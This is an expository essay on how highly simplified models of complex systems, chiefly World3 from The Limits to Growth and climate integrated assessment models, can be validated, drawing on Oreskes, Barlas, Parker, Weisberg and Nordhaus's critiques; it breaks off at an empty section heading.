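# Validating highly simplified models of complex systems: World3, integrated assessment models and forecasts of collapse

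## What these models contain and what they claim

Some computer models represent a society, or the whole world, by a handful of totals. Such a model has one number for world population, another for industrial output, and perhaps a single "pollution" figure that combines lead, pesticides and nuclear waste. Modellers build these models to study questions that span decades, such as whether economic growth can continue or how fast to cut carbon emissions. Nobody can answer these questions by experiment, and good records go back only a few generations. The most famous of these models is World3, the simulation behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Most World3 runs show population and industry growing into the 21st century and then collapsing. Integrated assessment models (IAMs), which link the economy, energy or land use to the climate, now have more influence on policy. The Intergovernmental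 Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, drew on 1,134 scenarios from 30 global IAMs for its fifth assessment report.

Validation means testing whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose. This is harder when a model uses aggregate variables, each a single number that stands for many different things, and a reductive structure, which replaces many distinct processes with a few relations between those variables. Such a model has few outputs to compare with measurements. No instrument measures "pollution" as a whole, so a tester has to choose a proxy, a measured series that takes its place. The conclusions a test can support also depend on what the model contains and what its builders say it can do.

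### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

World3 is a system dynamics model. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had worked on automatic control, developed system dynamics in the 1950s to explain, among other things, why firms alternate between hiring and layoffs. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials, and sketched a model of the world on the flight home. His colleague Dennis Meadows led the team that developed this model into World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) presented the results to the public.

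The model consists of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a tank: people, factories, farmland, ore in the ground. A flow fills or drains the tank: births, deaths, investment, mining. At each time step the computer applies the same rule to every stock:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Nobody disputes that a stock changes by its inflows minus its outflows. The arguments are about what sets the flows. The science writer Brian Hayes translated World3 line by line into JavaScript for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) and counted about 150 equations, of which only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest link one part of the model to another, such as health spending to life expectancy, and no conservation law restricts their form. They also account for most of the model's roughly 400 constants, table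 entries and starting values. So World3 is simple compared with the world, but its builders still had to make many choices.

A feedback loop forms when a stock influences its own flows. Two of these loops drive growth in World3. More people have more children, who later become parents, and more factories make more output, part of which is new factories. Around 1970 world population was growing at 2.1 percent a year, which doubles it in 33 years, and industrial output at 7 percent, which doubles it in ten. System dynamics modellers call these loops positive because they amplify a change, while negative loops counteract it. For example, a larger population has more deaths, and a larger stock of machines has more machines wearing out. Hunger, pollution and costly ore enter the model through negative loops, by raising the death rate or reducing investment in industry.

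Many of these effects arrive late. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and a pollutant may take even longer to harm anyone. Meadows and colleagues give the example of DDT, an insecticide that moves slowly through the sea into fish. In one simulation, DDT use falls steadily from 1970 to zero in 2000, but the amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years and returns to its 1970 level only in 1995. Delays do little damage in a system that changes slowly, but when population and industry grow exponentially, they can go well past a limit before the effects that would slow them appear. While beyond it, they may use up what supported them. The team called this pattern overshoot and collapse.

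The model often represents the effect of one variable on another with a table function, a curve that the modeller draws and stores as a short list of points. Some of these curves have decent support. For resource use per person, the team set the 1970 world average at 1, with industrial output of about $230 a head. The United States, at about $1,600 a head, came out at 7. They assumed that other countries would follow the American path, a steep rise and then a plateau, and cited steel and copper consumption as evidence. For the effect of pollution on life expectancy, they had almost no global data. They tried several curves, found that the model's general behaviour hardly changed, and kept a cautious one in which ten times the 1970 pollution does almost nothing and a hundred times does great harm.

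The equations fall into five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Industry supplies tractors and fertiliser to agriculture, uses up resources, pollutes, and pays for services such as schools and clinics. Food, services, pollution and crowding determine how long people live. The model does not divide the world into countries, and it has only one generic resource and one class of long-lived pollutants. Critics attacked this lumping from the start.

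### From depleted mines to falling food supply

The best-known run ends because resources run down. The resource sector, much simplified, comes to two lines:

resources next year = resources this year − population × resource use per person

extraction share = curve(resources left ÷ resources at the start)

Nothing flows into the resource stock, so it can only shrink. The extraction share is the fraction of industrial capital (mines, wells, smelters) that society ties up in getting resources out of the ground, and it rises as the easy deposits go. Two more lines connect it to industry:

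industrial output = capital × (1 − extraction share) ÷ 3

capital next year = capital this year + investment − capital ÷ 14

The 3 and the 14 come from Wolfram's *Scenario_2*, a documentation page for a re-implementation of the 2004 version of the model. It takes three units of capital to make one unit of output a year, and capital lasts 14 years on average. (The full equation also has a factor for shortages of labour.)

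As extraction takes more of the capital stock, industry must reinvest a larger share of its output to replace what wears out. With 300 units of capital and 5 percent of it in extraction, output is 95 units a year. About 21 units of capital wear out each year, so replacing them takes 23 percent of output. If extraction takes 50 percent of capital, output drops to 50 and replacement takes 43 percent. In this parameter set, consumer goods always get 43 percent of industrial output, and investment gets what remains after agriculture and services receive their shares. Once extraction takes more than about 62 percent of capital, the stock shrinks even if agriculture and services receive nothing.

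The decline then reinforces itself, because less capital means less output and so even less investment. Food production falls along with industry because agriculture has come to depend on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Services decline too. The population is young, so it keeps growing for a while and worsens the shortage per person, until lack of food and health care raises the death rate.

In the extraction curve that Wolfram lists for the scenario with doubled resources, the share of capital needed for extraction stays at 5 percent until four fifths of the resources are gone, reaches 10 percent when a tenth is left, and then climbs to 100 percent as the last tenth disappears. In the 1972 version of the run, about 95 percent of the original resources remained in 1970, so the mechanism that ends growth had hardly begun to act during the seventy years that the team could compare with history.

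### Four scenarios and two versions

The team ran World3 many times under different assumptions. Four of the runs recur in later work, and the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* identifies them as scenarios 1, 2, 6 and 9 of the 2004 edition of the book.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Why growth ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAU, business as usual (1) | Past patterns of behaviour continue | Extraction absorbs capital; industry, food and services fall |
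| BAU2 (2) | As BAU, with twice the resources | Pollution raises deaths and cuts food production |
| CT, comprehensive technology (6) | More accessible resources, pollution control, higher land yields, protection against erosion, efficient resource use | The technologies cost so much that living standards decline, though moderately |
| SW, stabilized world (9) | Technologies like those of CT, plus birth control, small families and a ceiling on industrial output | Society chooses to stop; no collapse follows |

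Doubling the resources in World3 changes little because consumption grows exponentially. The 1972 team assumed a supply that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by, say, 4 percent a year, that supply lasts about 60 years, and twice the supply lasts about 76. The extra 16 years is roughly the time consumption takes to double. Wolfram reports that industry grows for about 20 years longer in BAU2 than in BAU, which is the same order of magnitude.

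Accounts of BAU2 disagree about what causes its collapse. Meadows and colleagues attribute it to a surge of pollution that overwhelms nature's capacity to absorb it, while Wolfram attributes it to the rising cost of extraction. The pollution account seems to fit the parameters better, since extraction stays cheap in this run until very late. The 2004 version of BAU2 has a larger resource stock, and its parameters also make extraction cheaper from 2002 onwards.

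The SW scenario took several attempts. In the 1972 experiments, holding population constant was not enough, because industrial capital kept growing and exhausted the resources. Holding capital constant too kept the world stable for a time, until resource shortages undermined it. The world stayed stable to 2100 only when both policies were combined with recycling, pollution control and soil protection. The starting date also mattered. In a gentler variant, where couples want two children and have perfect birth control, the team moved the start from 1975 to 2000. During the 25-year wait, the world used as many resources as it would have used in 125 years with the earlier start.

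The labels do not mean quite the same thing in every edition. The team recalibrated World3 for a second book in 1992 and revised it for a third in 2004. According to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023), the 2004 version, World3-03, added a sector in which technology adapts to conditions, a measure of humanity's ecological footprint and an index of human welfare. It is also a larger program, with 41 state variables by the count in Wolfram's *World3*, though some of these are probably the small internal stocks that represent delays. CT changed most between editions. When the 1972 team applied all its technologies at once, soil erosion, resource exhaustion and pollution together ended growth in a crisis. The 2004 CT has faster technical progress and shows only a moderate decline.

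The later comparisons with data used different versions of World3. Graham Turner, who published comparisons in 2008, 2012 and 2014, took BAU, CT and SW from the 1972 book. Branderhorst (2020), in a Harvard master's thesis titled *Update to Limits to Growth*, took all four scenarios from World3-03 and repeated the 1972 comparison separately. The journal version, *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), is by the same author under another surname.

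### Integrated assessment models, small and large

The name "integrated assessment model" covers two kinds of model that share little beyond an interest in climate policy.

Cost-benefit IAMs are small. The best known is DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus, an early and severe critic of World3. Others include PAGE and FUND. DICE treats the world economy as a single producer whose output causes emissions, which cause warming, which destroys a fraction of output. That fraction rises with the square of the temperature increase. The model then searches for the path of emission cuts that gives the highest welfare over time, weighing the cost of cutting against the damage avoided. Governments have used models of this kind to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide. DICE fits in a spreadsheet, so anyone can see how it reaches its answer, and disputes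 centre on a few assumptions such as the damage curve and the discount rate. The damage curve is a single line, chosen by the modeller, that represents crop failures, floods, heat deaths and all other harms, much as World3 uses one curve to relate pollution to life expectancy.

Process-based IAMs such as GCAM, IMAGE, REMIND and MESSAGE-GLOBIOM are large models that represent energy supply in technical detail, along with land use and the wider economy. They usually advance in steps of five or ten years. Most leave out the damage that climate change will do. Instead, the user typically sets a target, such as keeping warming below 2 °C, and the model looks for a cheap way to reach it. Some versions assume that everyone foresees prices perfectly for a century. The result describes what a well-informed planner would do, and the modellers do not offer it as a forecast of what governments and firms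 will do. These models lump less together than DICE or World3 do, but the extra detail means that outsiders often cannot tell why a run came out as it did.

World3 is about as aggregated as DICE, but it does not optimise. It simulates what would happen if people kept behaving as its curves describe.

### Values, behaviour modes and dates

Models of either family can support claims about a variable's value in a given year, about a behaviour mode, or about the date of a turning point. A behaviour mode is the general shape of a trajectory (steady growth, levelling off, oscillation, or overshoot and collapse). Meadows and colleagues explain the distinction with a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go or when it will land requires exact knowledge of the throw and the wind.

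Each kind of claim needs a different test. A modeller can compare a predicted value with a measurement if a reasonable proxy exists. Testing a behaviour mode means changing the constants, the curves or the equations themselves and checking whether the shape persists. Predicted dates are less robust than either, because they depend on poorly known quantities such as the size of the resource stock. Doubling that stock delays the end of growth by about two decades but does not prevent the collapse. A modeller who predicts a date also has to specify which variable peaks then. In the reference run of the team's 1974 technical report, industrial output per person peaks in 2015, population in 2030 and pollution in 2035.

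A model's success on one kind of claim does not show that it will succeed on another. Branderhorst notes that several of the curves in the four scenarios separate clearly only after 2020. Before then, runs that end in collapse and runs that end in mild decline can give nearly the same values, so a good match with the measurements is weak evidence of which shape will follow.

World3's creators called its runs scenarios, not predictions. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) states that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", leaves the vertical scales off its graphs, and says that the exact timing of events has no meaning. In their synopsis of the 2004 edition, Meadows, Randers and Meadows again present the runs as scenarios, a set of different possible patterns between 1900 and 2100. The 1972 book also limits the model's validity to the part of each run before growth ends, because the modelers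 had not tried to imagine how people would behave in a collapse.

The same book nevertheless concludes that, without major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and that the most probable result is a sudden and uncontrollable decline. This is a claim about a behaviour mode and the latest date by which it will occur. American Scientist objects that such blunt statements are hard to reconcile with the disclaimers, especially when the modellers offer the model as a guide to policy. The objection is fair, but it also shows which claim needs testing. Evidence that growth can level off smoothly under the assumptions of BAU would refute that claim. A wrong figure for world population in 1993 would not, because the modellers said that getting it right to within a few percent would take a far more complicated model.

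## Whether such a model can be validated in principle

Some critics think no test could validate a model like World3, however well its output matched the data. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known argument for this view in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They wrote about models of groundwater and of reactions between water and rock, which were relevant to whether nuclear waste could be stored safely under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but they thought many biological and economic models could not be validated either.

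### Why agreement with data cannot prove a model

To verify a model, in their terms, is to show that it is true. To validate it, strictly speaking, is only to show that it is consistent and has no detectable flaws, and a computer program can pass that test even if its predictions for a particular place are wrong. Oreskes and colleagues were objecting to a looser usage. The US Department of Energy, for instance, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Their argument that nobody can determine this goes roughly as follows:

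1. A person can prove a statement only in a closed system, one whose description omits nothing that matters. Mathematics has such systems.
2. Models of natural systems are always open.
3. Different models can produce the same output.
4. Inferring that a model is true because its output matches the data is a logical fallacy.

So a match can support a model to some degree, but it can never establish that the model is right.

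"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" explains openness with the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker goes out because her mother has died. The promise was honest but incomplete. World3 is incomplete in many more ways. It has no countries, so it leaves out wars, embargoes and migration. Some of its inputs, such as the size of the resource stock, are guesses. Its data also depend on assumptions, such as the choice of a proxy for pollution.

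Averaging also makes the model more open, because a curve that is exactly right for every person can still be wrong for the world. World3's curve for resource use gives 1 unit per person at an industrial output of $230 per person and 7 units at $1,600. If half of the world's people lived at each level, their true average use would be 4 units. World3 uses only the average output, $915, and gives a figure above 4 because the curve rises steeply before it flattens.

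Non-uniqueness arises easily in a model made of stocks and flows. A population with 34 births and 13 deaths per thousand people grows by 2.1 percent a year, and so does one with 40 births and 19 deaths. A modeller who overstates both rates by the same amount gets the right population curve, but the model will respond wrongly when health care improves. Oreskes and colleagues warn that errors can cancel in this way without anyone being able to tell. Separate records of births and deaths would expose this mistake, but no such records exist for total resources, so the data up to 2020 can hardly distinguish BAU from BAU2.

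The fallacy in the fourth step is affirming the consequent. A visitor who finds the speaker at home revising the paper cannot conclude that it is raining. Likewise, if World3 is right, population and industrial output should both have grown in the late twentieth century. They did, but they would also have grown in a world far from any limits. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that something is wrong, though it may not show what. If World3's pollution curve does not match the data, the fault could be in the equations, a constant or the choice of proxy.

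Such a model can still be confirmed, but only partially and by degrees. Oreskes and colleagues say that observations support a model more strongly when they are numerous and varied. World3 has few outputs to compare with observations, and population, industry, food and pollution all rose together for most of the record, so matching all four supports the model much less than four independent matches would.

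They also had some evidence from practice. Hydrologists had checked the forecasts of groundwater models that fitted past data well, and in a review of five such studies, none of the forecasts had been accurate. Either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they did not expect. In several cases they had calibrated the model (chosen its parameter values to match past data) on a record too short to show the range of possible conditions. Five studies is a small sample, and groundwater systems differ from the world economy. But World3's seventy-year record is also too short to show that range, since it covers only growth.

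The logical part of the argument is not specific to World3. Oreskes and colleagues accept that scientists can never verify any hypothesis about nature, so the same logic applies to a tide table, which sailors are right to trust. The difference must lie in the kind of system and in the record of past forecasts. Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, later observed that successful prediction has mostly been limited to short, repetitive processes with few measurable variables, and has usually come after scientists corrected earlier failures. Tides fit that description, but a single turning point in the world economy decades away does not.

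Adding detail can make a model harder to test, because each new process brings parameters that someone has to estimate. Yet people tend to trust the more realistic model more, which Oreskes calls the complexity paradox. A large process-based IAM is therefore not necessarily easier to validate than World3 just because it leaves less out.

### Validity as usefulness

System dynamics modellers had answered this question differently before Oreskes and colleagues wrote. *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models* (Barlas and Carpenter, 1987) and its 1990 journal version, *Philosophical roots of model validation*, replied to critics who considered the method unscientific because it lacked formal, objective tests. Nordhaus, for example, had complained in 1973 that *World Dynamics*, Forrester's forerunner of World3, did not draw a single relationship from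 empirical studies.

Barlas and Carpenter trace the complaint that such models lack formal validation to logical empiricism, the early twentieth-century view that scientists can check statements one by one against neutral observations. Quine later undermined that view by arguing that scientists can test theories only as a whole, so they can always save one part by changing another. Kuhn undermined it by arguing that what scientists observe depends on the theories they already hold. If physics has no purely formal way to justify a theory, Barlas and Carpenter say, nobody should demand one of a social model. On their view, a model is more or less useful for a purpose rather than true or false, and validating it means gradually building confidence in that usefulness, partly through discussion between modellers and users.

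The two camps are closer on this point than their vocabulary suggests. Oreskes and colleagues also want models judged by degree, and recommend words such as "good", "fair" and "poor" in place of "validated".

Barlas and Carpenter do not accept every model. They keep statistical tests as a source of information, and Barlas later arranged practical tests in a sequence. They also set a demanding condition for causal models. A model that only extrapolates correlations needs only accurate output, but a system dynamics model is a theory about how something works, so its builder must also justify each equation. If one equation makes no causal sense, the whole model fails, even if its output fits. That condition has some force against World3, though less than it first seems. The claim that heavy pollution shortens lives makes causal sense. Critics doubt the size of the effect and the pollution level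 at which it begins, and a check for causal sense cannot settle either.

Defining validity as usefulness is a weak point, because a model can be useful for winning an argument or raising money. If validity rests on agreement between modeller and user, a persuasive model with a false conclusion might count as valid. Forrester wrote in 1968 that he had never met a lasting disagreement about validity where the system, the model and the purpose were all clear. Five years later Nordhaus attacked *World Dynamics*, and Forrester and two colleagues published a reply. Either that model's purpose was unclear, or a clear purpose is not enough to produce agreement.

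Barlas and Carpenter report that Ansoff and Slevin, reviewing Forrester's work in 1968, objected that he had neither given a clear criterion of validity nor said how closely he was aiming to match reality. Barlas and Carpenter treat that review as a product of the old philosophy, logical empiricism. But someone who rejects logical empiricism can still want to know how closely a model must match reality to be valid.

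### Testing a claim about the model

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, agrees with Oreskes and colleagues that scientists cannot establish a model's assumptions with certainty, but objects to saying that good data "confirm the model", because everybody knows from the start that most models are false. Nobody believes, for example, that the world has only one kind of resource. Talk of confirmation also encourages people to trust results that the test did not check, so a good match with population data might make World3's pollution curve look more credible. An earlier conference abstract, Parker's (2017) *Let’s not confirm (or falsify) our models*, warned of "confidence creep", apparently the same danger.

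Parker proposes to test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy can mean that using the model on one occasion achieves the purpose or, more demandingly, that a certain type of use is very likely to achieve it. The type of use includes who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the rise of the sea during a hurricane. It is adequate if forecasters who use it in their normal way will very probably predict correctly whether the water will pass a dangerous level at given places within 48 hours.

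Weather forecasters can test directly whether a model is reliable because they can compare its forecasts with many storms. World3's forecast concerns a single case, our planet in the twenty-first century. Testing it directly means waiting, and one success or failure would not show whether the model is reliable.

Parker allows for indirect tests, in which an evaluator checks the model in other situations and then judges how closely they resemble the one of interest. For example, scientists cannot wait for a nuclear accident to find out whether their model correctly predicts the spread of radioactive material, but they can test it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there gives only weak support for the model's predictions at the reactor. Similarly, matching seventy years of growth gives only weak support for a model's forecast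 of collapse.

This approach makes non-uniqueness less of a problem. If the purpose is to predict one number, two quite different models can both be adequate, and errors that reliably cancel do no harm. But a purpose can also require the right answer for the right reasons, as policy advice usually does. A government that wants to prevent a collapse needs to know whether costly extraction or pollution would cause it, so a model that gets only the date right will not help.

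Scientists can judge a model inadequate for one purpose and still use it for another. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists excluded some CMIP6 models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

### Models that are false on purpose

Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* starts with models whose builders deliberately distort reality. His example is the beech forest that once covered much of central Europe, with patches of other trees of different ages and sizes. One model, by Wissel, divides the forest into squares that pass through four stages, from open ground to mature beech, and adds a rule that when an old beech falls, the sun can scorch and kill its neighbour to the north. The model produces a patchy forest from a random start. A later model, BEFORE,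 adds tree height and the effect of storms. Neither model is close to a true description of a forest, yet ecologists count BEFORE as validated because the patches appeared without its builders writing them into the rules.

Weisberg argues that validating such a model means confirming a hypothesis about how the model relates to the world. The hypothesis can be true even though the model is not. Scientists' goals for the model determine what the hypothesis must contain.

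Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, makes this more exact. List the features that matter and count how many the model and its target share. In the simplest version, where all features weigh the same,

similarity = shared features ÷ (shared features + features of the model only + features of the target only)

The result runs from 0 to 1. Scientists weight the features according to their goals, and for some goals they leave out whole terms. In "how-possibly" modelling, a scientist wants only to show that some plausible mechanism could produce an observed pattern, whether or not it is the real one. The economist Thomas Schelling did this for segregated cities. In his model, people move when fewer than 30 percent of their neighbours are like them, and this is enough to sort them into separate districts.

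World3 looks like a model of this sort, since it shows how growth, limits and delays could lead to collapse. But Schelling could point to real segregated cities, while World3 offers a possible mechanism for a collapse of the world economy that has not happened. Part of the result is also built into the equations, because nothing refills the resource stock and growth that depends on it must eventually stop. The interesting result is that the model overshoots instead of levelling off gently, since the modellers did not write that in directly.

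Khosrowi points out in *Getting Serious about Shared Features* that Weisberg's formula leaves open when a model and its target share a feature. The feature could be identical in both, numerically close enough, or just similar, and Khosrowi finds serious difficulties with each reading. The choice matters a great deal for World3, because if the feature is "industrial output declines", a two percent dip and the end of industrial civilisation both have it.

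### Purposes that a model can fail

Judging a model by its usefulness for a purpose can make failure impossible if the modeller chooses the purpose after seeing the results. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel 1996) reports a case that comes close. In 1977 Mankin and colleagues defined a valid ecosystem model as one whose every behaviour corresponds to something in a real ecosystem. No model could meet that standard, so they suggested judging models by usefulness instead, and called a model useful if it got some behaviour right. Parker advises evaluators who cannot tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose to consider an easier one, such as showing what might happen instead of what will. This is sensible advice, and an honest modeller will also say that the claim has become weaker, but someone who keeps moving to easier purposes will eventually find one that the model cannot fail.

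Rykiel recommends stating a model's purpose, performance criteria and context before testing it. He thinks the most common problem with ecological and environmental models is that nobody states the criteria. Once they are stated, validation has a yes-or-no answer, depending on whether the model meets them. This kind of validation tests the model's performance, not the truth of its theory, and modellers have to repeat it when the context changes. A good record during growth would therefore not validate the model for a period of decline.

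Suppose a model's purpose is to predict world food output ten years ahead to within 10 percent. Output is 100 now, and the model predicts 125. If output turns out to be 105, the model has failed, whatever general insight it offers. Passing would mean less than it seems to, because a simple trend of 2 percent growth a year gives 122 and would probably pass too. Failing, like getting a population figure wrong, would also leave World3's claim about collapse almost untouched.

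The aim to "show the general dynamics of growth on a finite planet" specifies no variable, date or size of change. Growing output can be read as limits that have not arrived yet, slowing output as limits arriving, and falling output as proof that the model was right. Qualitative claims can be more specific than this. Weisberg describes a study of nomadic herdsmen in north Cameroon, who negotiate with farmers for pasture. The study compared a theory in which herdsmen consider only cost with one in which they remember who agreed and who refused in the past. Real herdsmen keep up social ties across many villages, and only the model with memory reproduced that pattern. The test needed no precise number because the pattern was specific and had been observed, and the rival theory failed to produce it.

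Oreskes and colleagues would still ask who decides what is acceptable. They raise this objection to purpose-relative validation in the nuclear waste case, where "adequate" meant compliance with regulations that might themselves be inadequate. It is a good question, and philosophy does not answer it. Whoever chooses a tolerance should defend it by the consequences of an error. In a world of eight billion people, a 10 percent error in food output equals the food of 800 million. That may be tolerable in a rough comparison of policies, but it is far too large for planning emergency reserves.

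A workable standard is that a test of validity needs a stated claim, a tolerance fixed in advance, and a possible result that would count as failure. The table applies this standard to four claims, with tolerances chosen only for illustration.

| Claim | Tolerance | What would count as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World food output ten years from now will be what the model gives | 10 percent | Output outside that range |
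| If the world keeps to BAU's assumptions, industrial output per person will peak by 2072 and then collapse | A fall of at least a third within 30 years | No peak by 2072, or a smaller fall |
| In World3, doubling the resources does not prevent collapse | The same definition of collapse | A run with doubled resources and no such fall |
| World3 shows the general dynamics of growth | None | Nothing specified |

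The claim about doubled resources is only about the model, so anyone with a copy of World3 can check it today. The forecast of a peak by 2072 is about the world, but it is conditional, so if it failed, defenders could always say that policies had changed. To rule out that defence, they would have to state beforehand how large a change in policy would make the forecast no longer apply.

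## Testing the equations and the lumped variables

Each equation in World3 is a claim about how some part of the world works, so a tester can learn a good deal about the model before comparing any output with history. *Model validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) orders the tests of a system dynamics model, starting with the equations and ending with the historical record.

### Structure before output

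The modeller starts with direct structure tests, which compare each equation with what people know about the real system, without running the model. Next are structure-oriented behaviour tests, in which the modeller runs the model under conditions that would expose a faulty equation, for example by setting a parameter to an absurd value. If somebody has changed the real system, say by introducing a new policy, the modeller can make the same change in the model and see whether it responds as the real system did. Behaviour pattern tests come last. They compare the model's ordinary output with the record, focusing on trends, cycles and lags more than on values in particular years.

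Barlas puts structure tests first partly because a modeller should respond differently to each kind of failure. If a model fails a structure test, the modeller must rework the equations rather than change a parameter. If it then fails a pattern test, the modeller may adjust parameters, because the equations have already passed. Someone who began with the output would adjust parameters until the curves fitted, and the good fit would hide any bad equation. Another paper by Barlas, *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, describes the aim as "right behavior for the right reasons". Mihajlo Mesarovic, an engineer who co-directed a rival world model, took a similar view of tuned models in Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982), *Groping in the dark*, a book about the first decade of global modelling.

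There is a further reason to rely on structure tests for World3. Barlas notes that standard statistical tools hardly apply to a single boom followed by a bust, and recommends comparing visible features such as the height of the peak. World3 forecasts a single boom and bust, but the record so far covers only the boom, so the peak can't yet be compared with data.

Structure tests have weaknesses too. In a later set of slides, *Credibility, validity and testing of Dynamic Simulation Models*, Barlas calls the direct ones "highly qualitative and informal", because they depend on what the tester already knows. Equations that look sensible one by one can also produce absurd behavior together. The National Academies' *Macro-Level Formal Models* describes this as a limit of system dynamics, since a model can seem plausible at every level until someone runs it and compares it with the real world. Running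 the model under extreme conditions is meant to catch some of these cases. Barlas's group has written software for these tests that classifies the shape of each run.

Outsiders need the equations to do any of this, and the 1972 book did not print them. McGinnis (1973), in *Silly, yet important book*, a review for *Demography*, had to judge the model from the popular account and complained, among other things, that it had no age distribution, although the team had divided the population into age groups. The full documentation appeared in 1974, and even Nordhaus praised it. In *Groping in the dark*, the World3 team wrote that no global model, including theirs, had documentation that was clear, available and on time, and called this "a disgrace".

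### One equation under test

The equation for industrial output is a good one to try, since the collapse in BAU runs through it:

industrial output = capital × (1 − extraction share) ÷ 3

A unit check tests whether both sides of an equation have the same units. World3 measures capital in dollars and output in dollars per year, and the extraction share is a fraction with no unit, so the two sides match only if the constant 3 is a number of years. The 3 then means that industry owns capital worth three years of its full output, a figure an economist can look for in real accounts. Barlas adds that an equation must pass without dummy constants that mean nothing in real life. Otherwise a modeller could repair any mismatch by multiplying by a constant such as "one year per dollar".

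A unit check catches slips such as multiplying capital by its 14-year lifetime instead of dividing by it, but the most disputed parts of World3 pass automatically. The curve that links pollution to life expectancy converts one ratio into another, so it would pass with any numbers. The resource equation passes because the team invented its unit, defined as the amount of resources the average person used in 1970. Oil, copper and phosphate all have to be converted into that unit, and a unit check cannot show whether the conversion makes sense.

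Even World3's builders could lose track of what a lumped variable represented. Their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, described a stabilized world with industrial output of $350 per person per year, which it put at about the level of South Korea. Nordhaus (1992) replied in *Lethal Model 2* that income per person in the rich countries was about $20,170, 58 times as much. Dennis Meadows explained that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus recalculated on that basis and still found it too low by a factor of 11. The mistake was in the description of a scenario, so it does not affect the runs, but it is a large one to make about one of the model's main variables.

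An extreme-conditions test is more revealing here, because people often cannot say exactly what an economy will do in normal times but do know what should happen when there are no workers or no mines. The table uses the 300 units of capital from the earlier example.

| Condition | Output the equation gives | Plausible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No capital | 0 | Yes |
| Resources exhausted, extraction share 100 percent | 0 | Only if nothing can replace mined resources |
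| Extraction share 50 percent, but society recycles everything and mines nothing | 50 | No, since all the capital is free to produce 100 |
| No people, extraction share 5 percent | 95 | No |

The recycling case fails because World3 sets the share of industrial capital used for extraction by the fraction of resources remaining, regardless of how much is extracted. This probably matters little in SW, where society starts recycling while most of the stock remains and extraction is still cheap. It would matter in a run where people started recycling late, because industry would keep paying for mines that nobody used.

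Only the simplified equation fails in the case without people, because the full one has a factor for labour shortages. But Donella Meadows, another of World3's builders, was unhappy with that factor too. In *Groping in the dark*, she expressed great confidence in the model's qualitative conclusions but rather less in its numbers, some of which she called "pure guesses". She listed three structural assumptions that she found dubious and influential enough to worry about: the constant ratio of capital to output (the 3 in the equation), the generally weak effect of labour on output, and the treatment of investment as a residual.

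The last of these directly affects collapse. With 5 percent of the 300 units of capital in extraction, output is 95, about 21 units wear out each year, and consumer goods take 43 percent of output. If agriculture and services together take 30 percent, investment gets the remaining 27 percent, or about 26 units, and capital grows. If a food shortage raises their share to 36 percent, investment drops to 20 units and capital starts to shrink. A real society could protect its factories by buying fewer cars for a few years, but in World3, with these parameters, consumer goods keep their 43 percent and investment falls by the full amount.

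Nordhaus considers the constant capital-output ratio "of little importance", which seems to contradict Meadows, but each may be right about a different model. In the growth equations Nordhaus uses, output also depends on labour, land and resources, so each addition of capital raises output by less. In World3, labour usually has little effect and output rises in proportion to capital, so the ratio largely determines how fast industry can grow.

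### Measurement without data

In a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data", Nordhaus counted 43 variables joined by 22 non-linear relationships in *World Dynamics* and complained that the model rested on no empirical studies. Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence who defends the World3 work, replies in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018) that the modellers did calibrate to historical data but left the data off their graphs. He adds that Newton did not derive the law of gravitation by fitting curves either.

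The comparison with Newton is only partly valid. A scientist may get an equation from anywhere, but astronomers tested Newton's against precise observations of many bodies, and nobody has tested World3's curves in that way. John Sterman, himself a system dynamics modeller, has called ignoring numerical data "sloppy and lazy".

Two of Nordhaus's specific complaints make better test cases than the slogan. One was that in Forrester's equations, doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields would quadruple the output of pig iron. Bardi answers that Nordhaus looked at one equation in isolation, and that its interaction with the others ensures sensible results. This is a weak defence against a direct structure test, which examines equations in isolation on purpose, and Bardi does not demonstrate the correcting effect. World3's equation, however, does not have this problem. If capital and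 the resource stock both double, the fraction of resources left stays the same, so the share of capital used for extraction does too, and output doubles.

Nordhaus's other complaint was about births. He plotted birth rates in several countries against income, and Forrester's curve did not match them. Forrester had the better argument here, because the curve gives the effect of living standards with food, crowding and pollution held constant, whereas in the real countries all of these varied together. Forrester then ran the whole model and got a relation between birth rate and income that resembled the data. That reply is weaker than it looks, because it tests the model's combined output, where errors can cancel, instead of the single equation. A proper test would estimate the effect of income on births in real data while controlling for the other variables.

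By 1992 Nordhaus had softened the charge. *Lethal Model 2* criticises the World3 team for inventing its variables and equations instead of building on existing science, and for not trying to estimate the behavioural equations statistically, but it concedes that the team seems to have calibrated some of them, such as the one for population. This seems about right, since quite a few of World3's curves had no data behind them, although the model as a whole did draw on data.

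### Prices and substitutes

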